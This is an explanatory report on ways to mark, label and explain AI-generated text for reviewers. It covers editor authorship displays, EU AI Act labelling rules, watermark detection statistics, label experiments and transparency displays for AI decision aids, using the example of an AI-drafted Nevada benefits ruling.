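| Masking tape | New text from the AI | Torn where the writer inserted words, crumpled where the writer deleted some, stacked after repeated prompts |
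| Smudge | Existing text that the AI reworked, for example to change its tone | One streak, or segments that separate the AI's phrases from those in the prompt |
| Eraser crumb | A prompt, hidden until the reader clicks | Darker for a more complex prompt |
| Ghost text | The wording of the prompt | The instruction alone, or with its context |
| Glue residue | AI text that the writer later removed | The last discarded version, or all of them |
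| Stencil | Feedback from the AI | Solid if the writer acted on it, hollow if not, stacked for several rounds |
| Font | Handwriting for the writer, sans-serif for the AI | None |

DraftMarks would show the referee's sentence under torn and crumpled tape. Clicking the tape brings back the AI's original wording for five seconds, so a reader would see that the AI had written "without good cause".

Small deletions need more care because they can reverse a sentence's meaning. DraftMarks starts a new version when someone deletes at least ten characters from an AI passage, so deleting only the word "not" wouldn't start one. The software also stores the AI's complete original, so the missing word should be recoverable, but a text editor for legal rulings would still need to treat such a deletion as a major change.

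Some marks can also be wrong. DraftMarks treats text pasted from another program as AI-written, so testimony that the referee copied into the ruling would get masking tape. It uses a language model to estimate whether the writer acted on the AI's feedback, so a solid stencil may be wrong too.

The team first showed a simple version to 21 readers: seven schoolteachers, seven doctoral students who review academic papers, and seven general readers. Each saw a demonstration, assessed a text while thinking aloud, and then watched a recording of how the author had written it.

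Teachers wanted the most detail, including rejected suggestions, because it showed them where a student was struggling. They said that using this detail would require small classes and enough time to grade, and all seven taught at private schools with about 20 students per class. Academic reviewers had little time and mostly wanted to judge the finished paper. One called the AI marks "extra work", but some wanted to know whether the AI had supplied ideas or only polished the language. General readers looked for signs of effort and a human voice, and masking tape could sharply reduce their trust.

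DraftMarks has three views. Teachers get the fullest history. Academic reviewers see mainly AI-generated content and signs of repeated prompting. General readers see tape and smudges, so they can tell new AI text from changes of tone.

For the main test, Siddiqui and colleagues recruited 70 people in writing-related jobs such as teaching, journalism and copywriting. Everyone read a 600-word essay written with ChatGPT. Half used DraftMarks, and half saw the essay with the AI's sentences highlighted and the chat log beside it. The test therefore compared a detailed way of marking AI text with a simpler one.

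| | DraftMarks | Highlights and chat log |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 7 | 4.29 | 2.86 |
| Correct on where changes occurred | 51.4% | 2.9% |
| Correct on two questions about the use of AI feedback | 40.0% and 48.6% | 17.1% and 11.4% |
| Confidence in their assessment (1 to 7) | 5.81 | 5.27 |
| Had enough information about the writing process (1 to 7) | 5.74 | 5.24 |
| Could perceive the human effort (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 5.48 |

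About three-quarters of the difference in total score came from the three questions listed separately, which were about the essay's history. On the other four questions, the averages work out to about 72% with DraftMarks and 64% without.

The group with highlights rated its information at 5.24 out of 7 but answered fewer than half the questions correctly. Visible marks and a full chat log can evidently leave people feeling better informed than they are. A referee who reads a ruling with its AI-written text coloured could also overestimate how well informed they are.

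Users gave DraftMarks an average usability score of 80.5 out of 100, well above the usual benchmark of 68, and said the display added little effort. Only DraftMarks users answered these questions, so the study does not show whether it took more or less effort than highlights. One user wanted a clearer legend, and another wanted timestamps on the tape to show the order of events.

### Reading the marks without colour or sight

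Marking AI-written text by colour alone excludes some readers. People with red-green colour blindness may confuse HaLLMark's orange and green, and a black-and-white printout of a ruling shows neither colour. Underlines, brackets or patterns can convey the same information.

For people who use screen readers, which read a page aloud, the editor has to supply a label in words, such as "AI text". Some screen readers can announce colours and fonts on request, but a listener cannot tell from "orange" who wrote the text. At word level, the referee's edited sentence would need eight labels, because authorship switches seven times in 20 words. A single label such as "AI draft, eight words changed", with the details available on request, would be much easier to follow.

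The table compares the main options. The reading costs are inferred from how each display works, not from timed tests.

| Option | Reading effort | Without colour | With a screen reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey preview | Low, with one short suggestion at a time | Needs an outline or italics, and enough contrast to read | Must announce both the suggestion and its acceptance |
| Highlights | Low for whole paragraphs, high when authorship keeps switching | Need underlines, brackets or patterns | Need spoken labels, preferably one per sentence |
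| Different fonts | Constant, and handwriting styles are tiring in long texts | Work | Need labels, since a font's name does not identify the author |
| Timeline | High, because the reader leaves the text to match events with passages | Needs letters or shapes on the blocks | Needs a list of events with links to the text |
| Percentage | Very low | Works as a printed number | Works as text |
| Mark that opens a prompt | Low until opened, then as long as the prompt | Works if the symbol has a distinct shape | Needs a named button that works from the keyboard |

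A single figure for the whole document, such as "60% AI", is the quickest display to read but the least useful for finding a mistake, because it doesn't show a referee which sentences to check.

### Influence without copied words

All these displays work best when the AI's words remain in the text. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, looked for AI influence that remains after people rewrite the AI's text. They asked 47 people to answer an analytical question about an O. Henry short story and to write a creative version of it, with an AI suggestion for only one of the two tasks. The suggestion was either a complete answer to the question or an outline for the creative rewrite.

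Two people writing about the same story will share some words even without seeing an AI suggestion. The researchers therefore compared every response with the same AI suggestion, whether or not the participant had seen it. They measured word overlap by dividing the number of distinct words found in both texts by the number found in either. In the analytical task, overlap averaged 0.128 among participants who saw the AI's answer and 0.104 among those who did not. Responses from those who saw it also matched the AI's sentiment more closely.

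In the creative task, overlap was 0.087 with the outline and 0.082 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet 22 people said they had used the outline, compared with 15 for the complete answer. Across both tasks, about 60% of those who used a suggestion said it gave them direction, and 27% mentioned its wording. A highlighter that marked only copied words would miss much of that influence.

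The result does not isolate the effect of an outline, because the task changed along with the form of help. The tests were also exploratory, with several related measures and no correction for multiple comparisons. The suggestions contained no deliberate errors, so greater similarity was not necessarily a bad sign.

Welzel and Vincent built an editor in which writers save the AI passages they consult. As they type, bars beside the text update to show how closely the draft resembles those passages. Four students tried it. One noticed a bar jump after pasting AI text, another tried to lower the bars, and a third decided from the bars that there was room to rely on the AI more.

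The bars may make people more aware of borrowing, but writers can lower them by rephrasing a false statement without correcting it. A low reading can also be falsely reassuring, because a draft that barely resembles the AI's answer may still contain a factual error from it. The researchers warn against treating low similarity as a definition of good writing.

### Persistent marks, checking and stigma

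A grey preview helps the person deciding whether to accept a suggestion, but not a supervisor, an appeals body or anyone else who reads the document later. Persistent marks help these later readers, and also writers who return to their own work. One reader in the DraftMarks study doubted that they would remember their own prompts after a week or two.

Persistent marks also expose the writer to judgement. The HaLLMark writers' worries about readers and the general readers' reaction to masking tape suggest that a mark can make people trust a passage less before anyone has checked it. Some of that distrust may be justified, but none of these studies tested whether people distrusted the passages that were wrong, or planted errors to see whether marks helped people catch them.

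If a mark only makes reviewers more suspicious, they will reject more AI text, whether it is right or wrong. In signal detection terms, their response criterion (c) rises, but their sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell right text from wrong, stays the same. Sensitivity improves only if the mark leads reviewers to better evidence, such as the testimony behind a finding.

Marks can also direct limited checking time. Let m be the share of sentences that the AI wrote, and let e_A and e_H be the shares of AI and human sentences that contain an error. The overall error rate is

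e = m·e_A + (1 − m)·e_H

Suppose a reviewer has time to check a fraction k of all sentences, where k is no larger than m, and spots every error in the sentences they check. Choosing sentences at random finds a share k of the errors. Choosing only marked sentences finds

k·e_A / e

Checking only marked sentences finds e_A/e times as many errors as checking the same number of sentences at random, where e_A is the error rate in the AI's sentences and e is the rate in the whole document. Suppose an AI wrote 20% of the sentences in a ruling, and 10% of its sentences are faulty, compared with 2% of the human-written ones. The overall error rate is then 3.6%, so checking all the marked sentences finds about 56% of the errors, while a random check of the same size finds 20%. If the AI wrote 95% of the ruling and the AI and human error rates stay the same, checking a fifth of the sentences finds about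 21% of the errors with the marks and 20% without them.

The Nevada tool drafts the whole ruling, so highlighting all its text would give the referee almost no guidance. Marking the referee's own changes would be more useful to a later reader, because it would show where a person had intervened. The referee would benefit more from marks on the sentences that cite law or testimony. If human and AI sentences are equally likely to be wrong, marking authorship does not help people choose what to check, and text marked as AI-written still carries a stigma.

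An editor can store the origin data permanently and let each reader switch the marks on or off, which avoids clutter during drafting. HaLLMark, by contrast, lets writers remove labels because it is meant for self-monitoring, not enforcement. When writing a signed ruling, the referee could hide the marks but leave the stored record intact for an appeal.

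## Labels on finished content

When the referee signs and exports the ruling, the highlights and clickable prompts usually stay in the editor. Anyone who receives the finished document sees at most a label, a visible notice that AI generated or altered the content. A label is usually a symbol or a few words that apply to the whole item rather than to individual passages.

The designer first has to decide whether a label will describe how the content was made (a process label, such as "AI-generated") or warn about its effect (a harm label, such as "Misleading"). An accurate weather warning written by an AI would get only the process label, while a genuine photograph with a false caption would get only the harm label.

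Process labels also differ in how much AI involvement they imply. "Generated" suggests that the AI made everything, and "modified" suggests that it changed something a person had made. "Assisted" could mean anything from a spelling check to a full draft. The Nevada ruling, which an AI drafts and a referee edits, could plausibly carry any of the three labels. Readers may assume the most extreme meaning. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) summarises an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which people found headlines labelled "AI-generated" less credible, even when accurate, partly because they assumed full automation.

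The designer must also decide whether to use an icon, where and when the label appears, and how much detail to offer on request. In the EU, the law has limited these choices since August 2026.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives different duties to providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally. Providers must add machine-readable marks to the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. Deployers must put a visible label on deepfakes and on AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. The machine-readable marks do not satisfy the deployers' duty because, according to the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50, people must be able to notice the label without special tools or extra steps.

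| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 | Publication of the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of detailed measures |
| 20 July 2026 | Publication of the guidelines |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 starts to apply |
| 2 December 2026 | End of the grace period for machine-readable marking |
| 2 February 2027 | The Code's deadline for making watermark detectors work together |

An amending regulation, published on the EU's official legal database, EUR-Lex, gave providers a grace period of four extra months to add marking to systems already on the market before 2 August. That period has now ended. Deployers got no extension, as the law firm Freshfields points out in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), so their duty to label has applied since August.

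Only the Act is binding. The guidelines interpret it, and the European Commission had still not formally adopted them in July. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) made them applicable only after adoption, once the translations were ready. The Commission's official page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

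About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Signatories can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance, while non-signatories must show that their own measures are adequate. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU AI Act* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

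The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or manipulated image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission counts a cloned voice of a podcast's regular presenter as a deepfake, but not a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. Text can't be a deepfake, and it needs a label only if it informs a fairly large, open-ended readership about a matter of public interest. A newspaper's AI summary of an article on a town council decision needs a label, but a fantasy novel, an internal company document and a consultant's advice to a client do not.

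This leaves out much of what professional reviewers read. If an agency in the EU used a tool like Nevada's, the draft on the referee's screen would be an internal document, so Article 50 would not require a visible label. If the agency marked the AI's work, it would do so for its own reasons or under other rules, such as the Act's separate article on human oversight.

### Icons, position and timing

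An early draft of the Code sorted content into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". The drafters removed that taxonomy in the second draft, according to the European Commission. The final Code offers three optional icons instead:

- "AI GENERATED" is for content with no human-created elements and no human editorial control apart from prompting.
- "AI MODIFIED" is for human-made content that someone partly altered with AI, turning it into a deepfake or a text on a matter of public interest.
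- A basic "AI" icon is for content in which AI was involved, or for deployers who add their own wording or an interactive second layer.

The Commission tested the icons on users in several member states. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports that recognition of the basic icon improved when a text label such as "modified" accompanied it. This is unsurprising, since the letters "AI" alone don't distinguish a retouched photograph from an invented one. According to Orrick, the tests covered noticeability, recognition, understandability and trust. None of these measures whether people who understand the icon become better at judging the content.

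A ruling that an AI drafts and a person edits doesn't fit either of the worded icons. It isn't fully generated, because it has human-created elements, and it didn't start as a human text that the AI modified. Only the basic icon fits, and it needs extra words to be clear. The label "Drafted by AI, edited by the referee" would be more informative than any of the three icons.

The Code also covers position and timing.

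| Content | Where and when the label appears |
|---|---|
| Images | As soon as the viewer sees the image, with nothing covering the label |
| Video | At the start, after interruptions and at regular intervals |
| Audio without a screen | A spoken notice at the start, with reminders in long or live recordings |
| Published text | At the top, near the headline or in the colophon |
| Art, satire and fiction | Where it does not spoil the work, but no later than first exposure |

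A deployer who discloses AI use only in the end credits, the terms of service or a buried menu breaks EU rules. Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026) advises designers to pair any icon with plain text and to make sure the label survives when people download or reshare the content. Oddly, the rules allow a label in the colophon, the notice that lists the publisher and production details. A label beside the headline is safer, because many readers never look at the colophon and the European Commission considers a label inadequate if people can easily overlook it under normal conditions.

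The label must also work for people with disabilities. For example, the Code calls for high contrast and compatibility with screen readers.

### The exemption for reviewed text

AI-generated text on a matter of public interest needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The guidelines require the reviewer to have relevant knowledge and professional judgement, to examine the substance deliberately, and at least to check the facts. A spelling check, an automated review or a quick approval without engaging with the content is not enough. The publisher must also make the responsible party's identity and contact details easy to find.

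The exemption lapses if an AI changes the substance of the text after an editor has approved it, and the publisher must then treat the result as AI-generated again. Publishing software could support this rule by saving the approved version and sending the text back for review whenever an AI tool rewrites it. A new summary paragraph should trigger another review, but an automatic spelling correction need not.

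The Code requires deployers to document how they organise reviews but, as Freshfields points out, does not require them to record each one. Newsrooms therefore don't have to fill in a form for every article, but the exemption is hard to check from outside, because readers see no label whether an editor verified every fact or barely looked at the text. A list of the claims the editor checked and the sources used for each would be stronger evidence than a log of approvals.

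The exemption makes sense if the main danger is unchecked text, but less so if readers want to know who wrote it. A carefully reviewed article can be entirely AI-written and carry no EU label, so the absence of a label does not mean that a human wrote the text.

### Signed metadata and watermarks

For most content, the Code requires providers to use two kinds of machine-readable mark. One is signed metadata, which is stored in the file alongside the content. IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, concludes that only C2PA, an open standard for signed provenance records, currently meets the Code's description of this metadata.

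To make such a record, software computes a hash of the content and stores it with a statement that an AI generated or altered the item. It then signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether the record or the content has changed since. As with Humanly's certificates, the signature does not show that the statement was true. The record is also easy to remove, because a screenshot of a picture or a copied paragraph does not include the metadata.

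The other mark is a watermark, a pattern in the content itself that people can't perceive. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a well-known way to put one into text. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before choosing each token, the system uses a secret key to divide its vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens, then makes the favoured ones more likely to be chosen. A detector with the key repeats the division and counts how many favoured tokens the text contains.

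If ordinary text would contain a share γ of favoured tokens, and a text of T tokens contains G of them, the detector calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of favoured tokens in excess of the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of that excess in text without a watermark. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the watermark raises the favoured share to 60%.

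| Length in tokens | Favoured tokens | z | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 1.4 | About 1 in 13 |
| 200 | 120 | 2.8 | About 1 in 430 |
| 800 | 480 | 5.7 | Less than 1 in 100 million |

Making the text four times as long doubles z, so short texts give much weaker evidence. The Code does not prescribe this particular method, but the weaker evidence helps explain why it requires no mark on free-form text, such as a chat reply, below 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). Longer free-form text requires only a watermark, because it has no file format to hold metadata. Text in a PDF, Word or HTML file can carry both marks.

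Editing also weakens a watermark. If a person replaces half the tokens in the 200-token example, the favoured share falls to about 55% and z to about 1.4. The referee's 20-word sentence about the faulty wiring would be far too short for reliable detection even if none of its words had been replaced. A watermark may help show that a long document contains AI text, but a provenance record is much better for identifying which sentence the AI wrote.

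The European Commission exempts AI grammar corrections, translations and light polishing from marking, but not summaries or paraphrases that change a text's style, structure and meaning. An edit's effect therefore matters more than its size, so deleting the "not" from "The claimant is not eligible" should not be exempt.

The guidelines also exempt certain business systems whose output is strictly technical, reaches only a limited number of professionals inside the organisation and never leaves it. This output can include engineering designs and maintenance instructions. An engineer may therefore review material that has neither a visible label nor a hidden mark, even though a mistake in it could be serious.

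Providers who sign the Code must offer a way to detect their marks, in principle free of charge. For free-form text, they may restrict access to verified experts such as researchers, journalists and public authorities, because detection is less reliable. An ordinary reviewer may therefore be unable to check a pasted paragraph. Someone with access may have to try each provider's detector in turn. Signatories must remove the need for this search by 2 February 2027, for example with a shared detector or a readable signpost in the content that identifies the right detector.

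Even then, a negative result will be hard to interpret. The text may be human-written, but it may also be short, heavily edited, or from a system that adds no watermark.

### How labels affect belief

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* page, one purpose of these rules is to help people calibrate their trust in AI. If labels do that, people should become better at telling reliable from unreliable content.

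*Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared process labels, which only disclose the use of AI, with harm labels such as "False" and "Misleading". In two experiments, a total of 7,579 Americans saw social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. Every label reduced belief in the posts' claims, but process labels had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the posts, for example by sharing them. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, the results suggest that blunt harm labels such as "False" may work better than neutral process labels, while "Misleading" was weaker than expected.

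Pawelczyk and colleagues tested labels on AI images in April 2025 with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each person saw 12 posts in random order and judged whether the events shown had really happened. Six posts used genuine news photographs, and six used AI-generated or AI-altered images that had circulated on social media. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images carried either an "AI-generated" or a "Misleading" label.

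Both labels made the images seem less authentic, by an average of about 0.27 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, that would move an average image from the 50th percentile to about the 39th. The small print under "Misleading" also disclosed that AI had generated the media, so the comparison does not fully separate the effects of the two labels. The participants were young, with an average age of 31, and mostly well educated.

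The AI images in both experiments were misleading, so greater doubt was usually the right response, and neither experiment shows what happens when AI content is accurate. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, with over 1,300 people in the US and the EU. Labels on AI images reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. People also found false claims with human-made images more credible when labels were in use.

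Like marks inside a document, a label can make people less willing to believe claims without making them better at telling true from false. Suppose people believe 84% of true claims and 31% of false ones, and a label lowers these shares to 69% and 16%. Both fall by 15 percentage points. Sensitivity (d′) stays at about 1.5, while the criterion (c) moves from −0.25 to +0.25. A study that used only false claims would count the label as a success and miss the drop in belief in true claims.

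In an experiment by Lin and Zhang (2026), 433 people judged AI-written posts about science. A disclosure label made accurate posts less credible and false posts more credible. If this result holds elsewhere, such a label would make it harder for people to tell true posts from false ones. The experiment covered only one kind of content, so it is better evidence that labels can backfire than that they usually do.

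Höltervennhoff and colleagues also considered mislabelling, which becomes more serious if people rely heavily on labels. An "AI-generated" label on a genuine photograph could discredit it as evidence. The photographer would need a way to dispute the label, ideally by producing the original file and its signed record.

Labels may have less influence on arguments than on images. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest were not told who the author was. On average, the messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points. Of the people who saw an author label, 94.6% believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on how much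 the message persuaded people, how accurate they judged it to be, or how willing they were to share it.

The difference plausibly arises because a photograph serves as evidence that an event took place, and learning that an AI made it removes much of that evidence. An argument for a policy can be sound whoever wrote it, so its origin gives readers less reason to change their minds. A draft ruling is more like the argument, since knowing that an AI wrote it doesn't refute its reasoning.

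### What a missing label means

Labels also affect how people see unlabelled items. Suppose that 40% of the items in a feed are AI-made and half of those are labelled. Of every 100 items, 80 have no label, and 20 of those 80, or 25%, are AI-made.

In general, if a is the share of AI-made items and l is the share of those that have labels, and nobody labels human work by mistake, then

share of unlabelled items that are AI-made = a(1 − l) / (1 − al)

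Before labelling, a randomly chosen item had a 60% chance of being human-made. An unlabelled item now has a 75% chance. A missing label is therefore some evidence of human origin, but readers who treated it as proof would be wrong one time in four. If 90% of the AI-made items had labels, about 6% of the unlabelled items would be AI-made.

Mistaken labels make the labelled items uncertain too. If 5% of the 60 human-made items also get an AI label, three of the 23 labelled items, or about 13%, are wrongly labelled. The AI-made share of the unlabelled items rises slightly, to 26%.

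Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether labels on some images make people trust the rest more. They built on Pennycook and colleagues' finding that fact-checkers' warnings on some stories could increase belief in stories without a warning. In the German experiment, labels slightly increased the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images, by roughly 0.05 standard deviations, or about one-fifth of the direct effect.

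Some increase in trust in the unlabelled posts was justified. Six of the 12 posts were genuine, so without labels any given post had a 50% chance of being genuine. Once three AI images had labels, six of the remaining nine posts were genuine, or 67%. Participants didn't know these proportions, but anyone who did should have trusted the unlabelled posts more. The danger is that people could also trust the three unlabelled AI images more.

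A small average effect could still matter if the people who want to deceive are the ones who leave labels off. Suppose that, among the same 100 items, 10% of the human-made items, 10% of the labelled AI items and 40% of the unlabelled AI items are false.

| | Items | AI-made | False | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 20 | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Unlabelled | 80 | 20 | 14 | 17.5% |

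Of the 100 items, 16% are false. A reader who avoided every item with a label would read a higher proportion of false items than one who read all 100, even though the labels were correct about origin. The opposite could happen if most AI users were honest but careless. The effect depends on error rates that the label does not show.

Whether content is AI-generated is also a separate legal question from whether it is illegal. According to the European Commission, a label should not influence decisions about whether content is illegal. A labelled deepfake can still infringe a trademark, and an AI image that lacks the required label may be otherwise lawful.

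### More detail on request

A label can link to a fuller account of what the AI did. The EU plans an interactive second layer for its icons, which would add provenance data. News publishers also need a way to give readers more detail, because a short label such as "AI-assisted" leaves much of the AI's role unclear.

In a lab study presented in 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, 32 readers compared four ways to disclose how people and AI had worked together on a news article: a written notice, a timeline organised by who did the work, a timeline organised by task, and a chatbot that answered questions about how the article was made. Some of the articles were written mainly by humans and others mainly by AI.

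The written notice was the least effective at explaining the collaboration, and the chatbot gave the most detailed information. The timeline organised by role made the AI's contribution seem larger in articles written mainly by humans, while the timeline organised by task made readers see more human involvement in articles written mainly by AI. The layout of an accurate history can therefore change how much of the work readers credit to the AI.

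Tests of a disclosure should measure what readers conclude from it, as well as whether they like it. For example, a reader who has seen the timeline for a referee's ruling should be able to say who chose the outcome and who checked the citations. If most readers think the referee made checks that nobody made, the timeline needs a different layout or an explicit entry such as "citations not checked".

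Unlike a fixed record, a chatbot can generate a false explanation, so it should answer from the stored provenance record and link to the relevant entry. Readers also have to think of the right question to ask. Under EU rules, anything that takes extra steps to open can only supplement the visible label.

### From the public to professional reviewers

Most participants in these experiments judged posts or messages that had no direct consequences for them. A professional reviewer usually has source documents, relevant training and a duty to make a decision. A referee can look up a doubtful citation, which someone scrolling through a feed has little reason to do. The sizes of the effects on public belief therefore poorly predict how often a referee would reject a draft.

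Another difference is that a reviewer may see the same "AI-generated" label hundreds of times. In Nevada, every draft would carry the label, so it wouldn't help referees decide what to check. It might remind a new referee to check the draft, but the reminder would probably become less effective over time.

Partial labelling can mislead professionals as well as the public. For example, a claims office might receive reports from several companies, some of whose systems keep signed metadata while others strip it out. If the office's software marks the known AI reports and leaves the rest blank, reviewers may assume that people wrote the unmarked ones. The software should instead distinguish "AI-generated", "author confirmed as human" and "origin unknown". Most reports without metadata would belong in the last group.

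Harm labels could be more useful to professionals than to the public if they are specific. A label such as "This citation does not match the legal database" identifies a possible error and the evidence needed to confirm it, whereas "May be misleading" applies to almost any AI draft and gives a referee nothing to check. The citation warning would be just as useful on a sentence written by a person.

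## Showing the reasons and confidence behind AI advice

A warning that a citation does not match the legal database gives the referee one thing to check. To judge the whole recommendation, the referee also needs to know why the AI recommends denying the claim, what would happen if they signed the ruling, and how likely the advice is to be wrong. Displays that show this information provide automation transparency. Human-factors researchers have tested them for more than a decade, mostly on simulated military tasks.

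### Goals, reasons and projected outcomes

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed the model that many of these experiments use. The model builds on an older theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is happening, understands what it means and anticipates what comes next. It divides information about an automated system into three levels that match these steps. The table applies the levels to a screen for the Nevada referee, using the case of the claimant who left her job over faulty wiring.

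| Level | What the display shows | On the referee's screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's goals, current state and proposed action | "Deny the claim. Issue: did the claimant have good cause to leave?" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | The legal test, the documents used, and each finding of fact with a link to the testimony |
| 3 | Projected outcomes, chances of success and uncertainty | "The claimant would receive no benefits. The recommendation changes to 'approve' if she reported the wiring before she left." |

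This screen shows uncertainty as a condition rather than a percentage. A figure such as "80% confident" would suggest how much care to take, but the condition also identifies which testimony to read.

A display does not always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues point out that someone short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. A referee has more time and must put reasons in the ruling, so level 2 is hard to leave out.

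They also did not expect trust to rise with transparency. If a display reveals that a system is unreliable, people should trust it less. So if reviewers say in a survey that they trust an AI more after seeing its reasons, that is not evidence that the reasons helped.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reports a test of the levels with a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. People who saw all three levels understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its next state better than people who saw only the first two. Also showing the robot's uncertainty brought no further benefit. However, participants only watched the robot and did not have to accept or reject its advice.

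### Choosing between two vehicles

Researchers at the University of Western Australia use a task closer to the referee's, because every trial ends with a decision about a recommendation. The participant sends one of two uninhabited vehicles to search an area on a map. The vehicles differ in travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover them, and the weights of these three factors vary by mission. Hazards such as rain on a vehicle's route change its scores.

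A decision aid called the Recommender calculates the scores and proposes one vehicle as Plan A. The participant has 25 seconds to accept Plan A or choose the other vehicle, and then finds out which vehicle was right. When the advice is wrong, the Recommender has either left out a relevant hazard or miscalculated its effect.

The low-transparency display shows how the Recommender weighted the three factors. The high-transparency display also shows which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor and a bar graph of each calculation. A symbol above a bar marks a hazard that the Recommender counted and the amount it added or subtracted. If the Recommender missed a hazard, no symbol appears for it, and the participant can discover this by comparing the graph with the map.

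The designers also put harmless calculation errors into 10% of the missions with correct advice, so to succeed, participants had to work out whether a mistake mattered instead of rejecting every recommendation that contained one.

Tatasciore and colleagues gave 131 students 200 missions each, 100 with each display. The Recommender was right 75% of the time.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
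|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (H) | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected (R) | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Mental workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Accepting every recommendation would have produced 25 errors per 100 missions. The rates in the table work out to about 17.5 errors with low transparency and 13.5 with high transparency. Almost all of the improvement came from people accepting correct advice more often, and the change in how often they rejected wrong advice was not statistically significant.

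In practice missions without the Recommender, the students had chosen correctly about 83% of the time. They did no better with the Recommender and the low-transparency display. The comparison is rough, because they completed only 20 practice missions and did those first, but it suggests that a recommendation with little explanation helped them little. The team has since tested similar displays without the recommendation.

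Calculated from the average rates in the table, d′ rises from about 1.66 to 1.95, and about 0.26 of that 0.29 increase comes from the higher H. Reviewers can therefore become more sensitive, as d′ measures it, while letting through nearly as many wrong recommendations as before. Anyone who adds explanations to help reviewers catch bad advice should look at R separately.

A plausible reason for the pattern is that the graph does the arithmetic for participants. Someone who has miscounted a hazard can see the correct calculation and change their mind, which raises H. To catch an omission, they still have to compare the graph with the map, which may seem unnecessary when the graph looks complete. Similarly, a referee reading a draft ruling with well-organised reasons could find the argument sound and overlook a letter that the draft left out.

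### Why confidence labels brought no net benefit

For 67 of the students, each recommendation also had a "highly confident" or "somewhat confident" label, and each label appeared on half the missions. Their training explained that the labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the advice was right at exactly those rates. These students clearly used the labels, but they did no better overall than the 64 students without them.

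| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (H) | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected (R) | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

People accepted more advice of both kinds when the label was "highly confident" and less of both when it was "somewhat confident". Sensitivity did not change significantly. Tatasciore and colleagues attribute the lack of an overall effect to the equal number of missions with each label, which made the two shifts roughly cancel out.

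A calculation with the signal detection model shows how little there was to gain. If p is the probability that the advice is right and both kinds of error are equally harmful, a reviewer makes the fewest errors with the threshold

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

With a sensitivity (d′) of 1.8, the best decision criterion (c) is about −0.23 for advice that is right 60% of the time and −1.22 for advice that is right 90% of the time. The students' average c was almost exactly right on the "somewhat confident" missions but too cautious on the "highly confident" ones.

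The model predicts that a reviewer with this d′ who ignores the labels and uses the single best threshold for advice that is right 75% of the time would make 14.6 errors per 100 missions. Using the labels perfectly would reduce this only to 12.8. A reviewer who did so would also reject only 37% of the wrong advice marked "highly confident", because so little advice with that label is wrong. Making fewer errors in total then means accepting a lower R, which is reasonable in this task but might not be if one wrong ruling did great harm.

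Transparency could raise sensitivity, unlike the labels, because the bar graphs give the reviewer evidence about the case itself. The labels only help the reviewer decide how much evidence to demand.

Confidence information can be more useful when it separates good advice from bad more sharply. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots received advice about ice on the aircraft. The advice was right 89% of the time when confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. Some pilots reported rejecting all the low-confidence advice, which was a good strategy even though it meant rejecting the minority that was right.

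Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested the display of numerical confidence in a ship-steering task. Half of the 56 students saw a confidence percentage next to each recommendation to turn left or right. They followed 75.3% of the recommendations and 60.6% of the wrong ones. The students who saw no percentages followed 72.2% and 51.3%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

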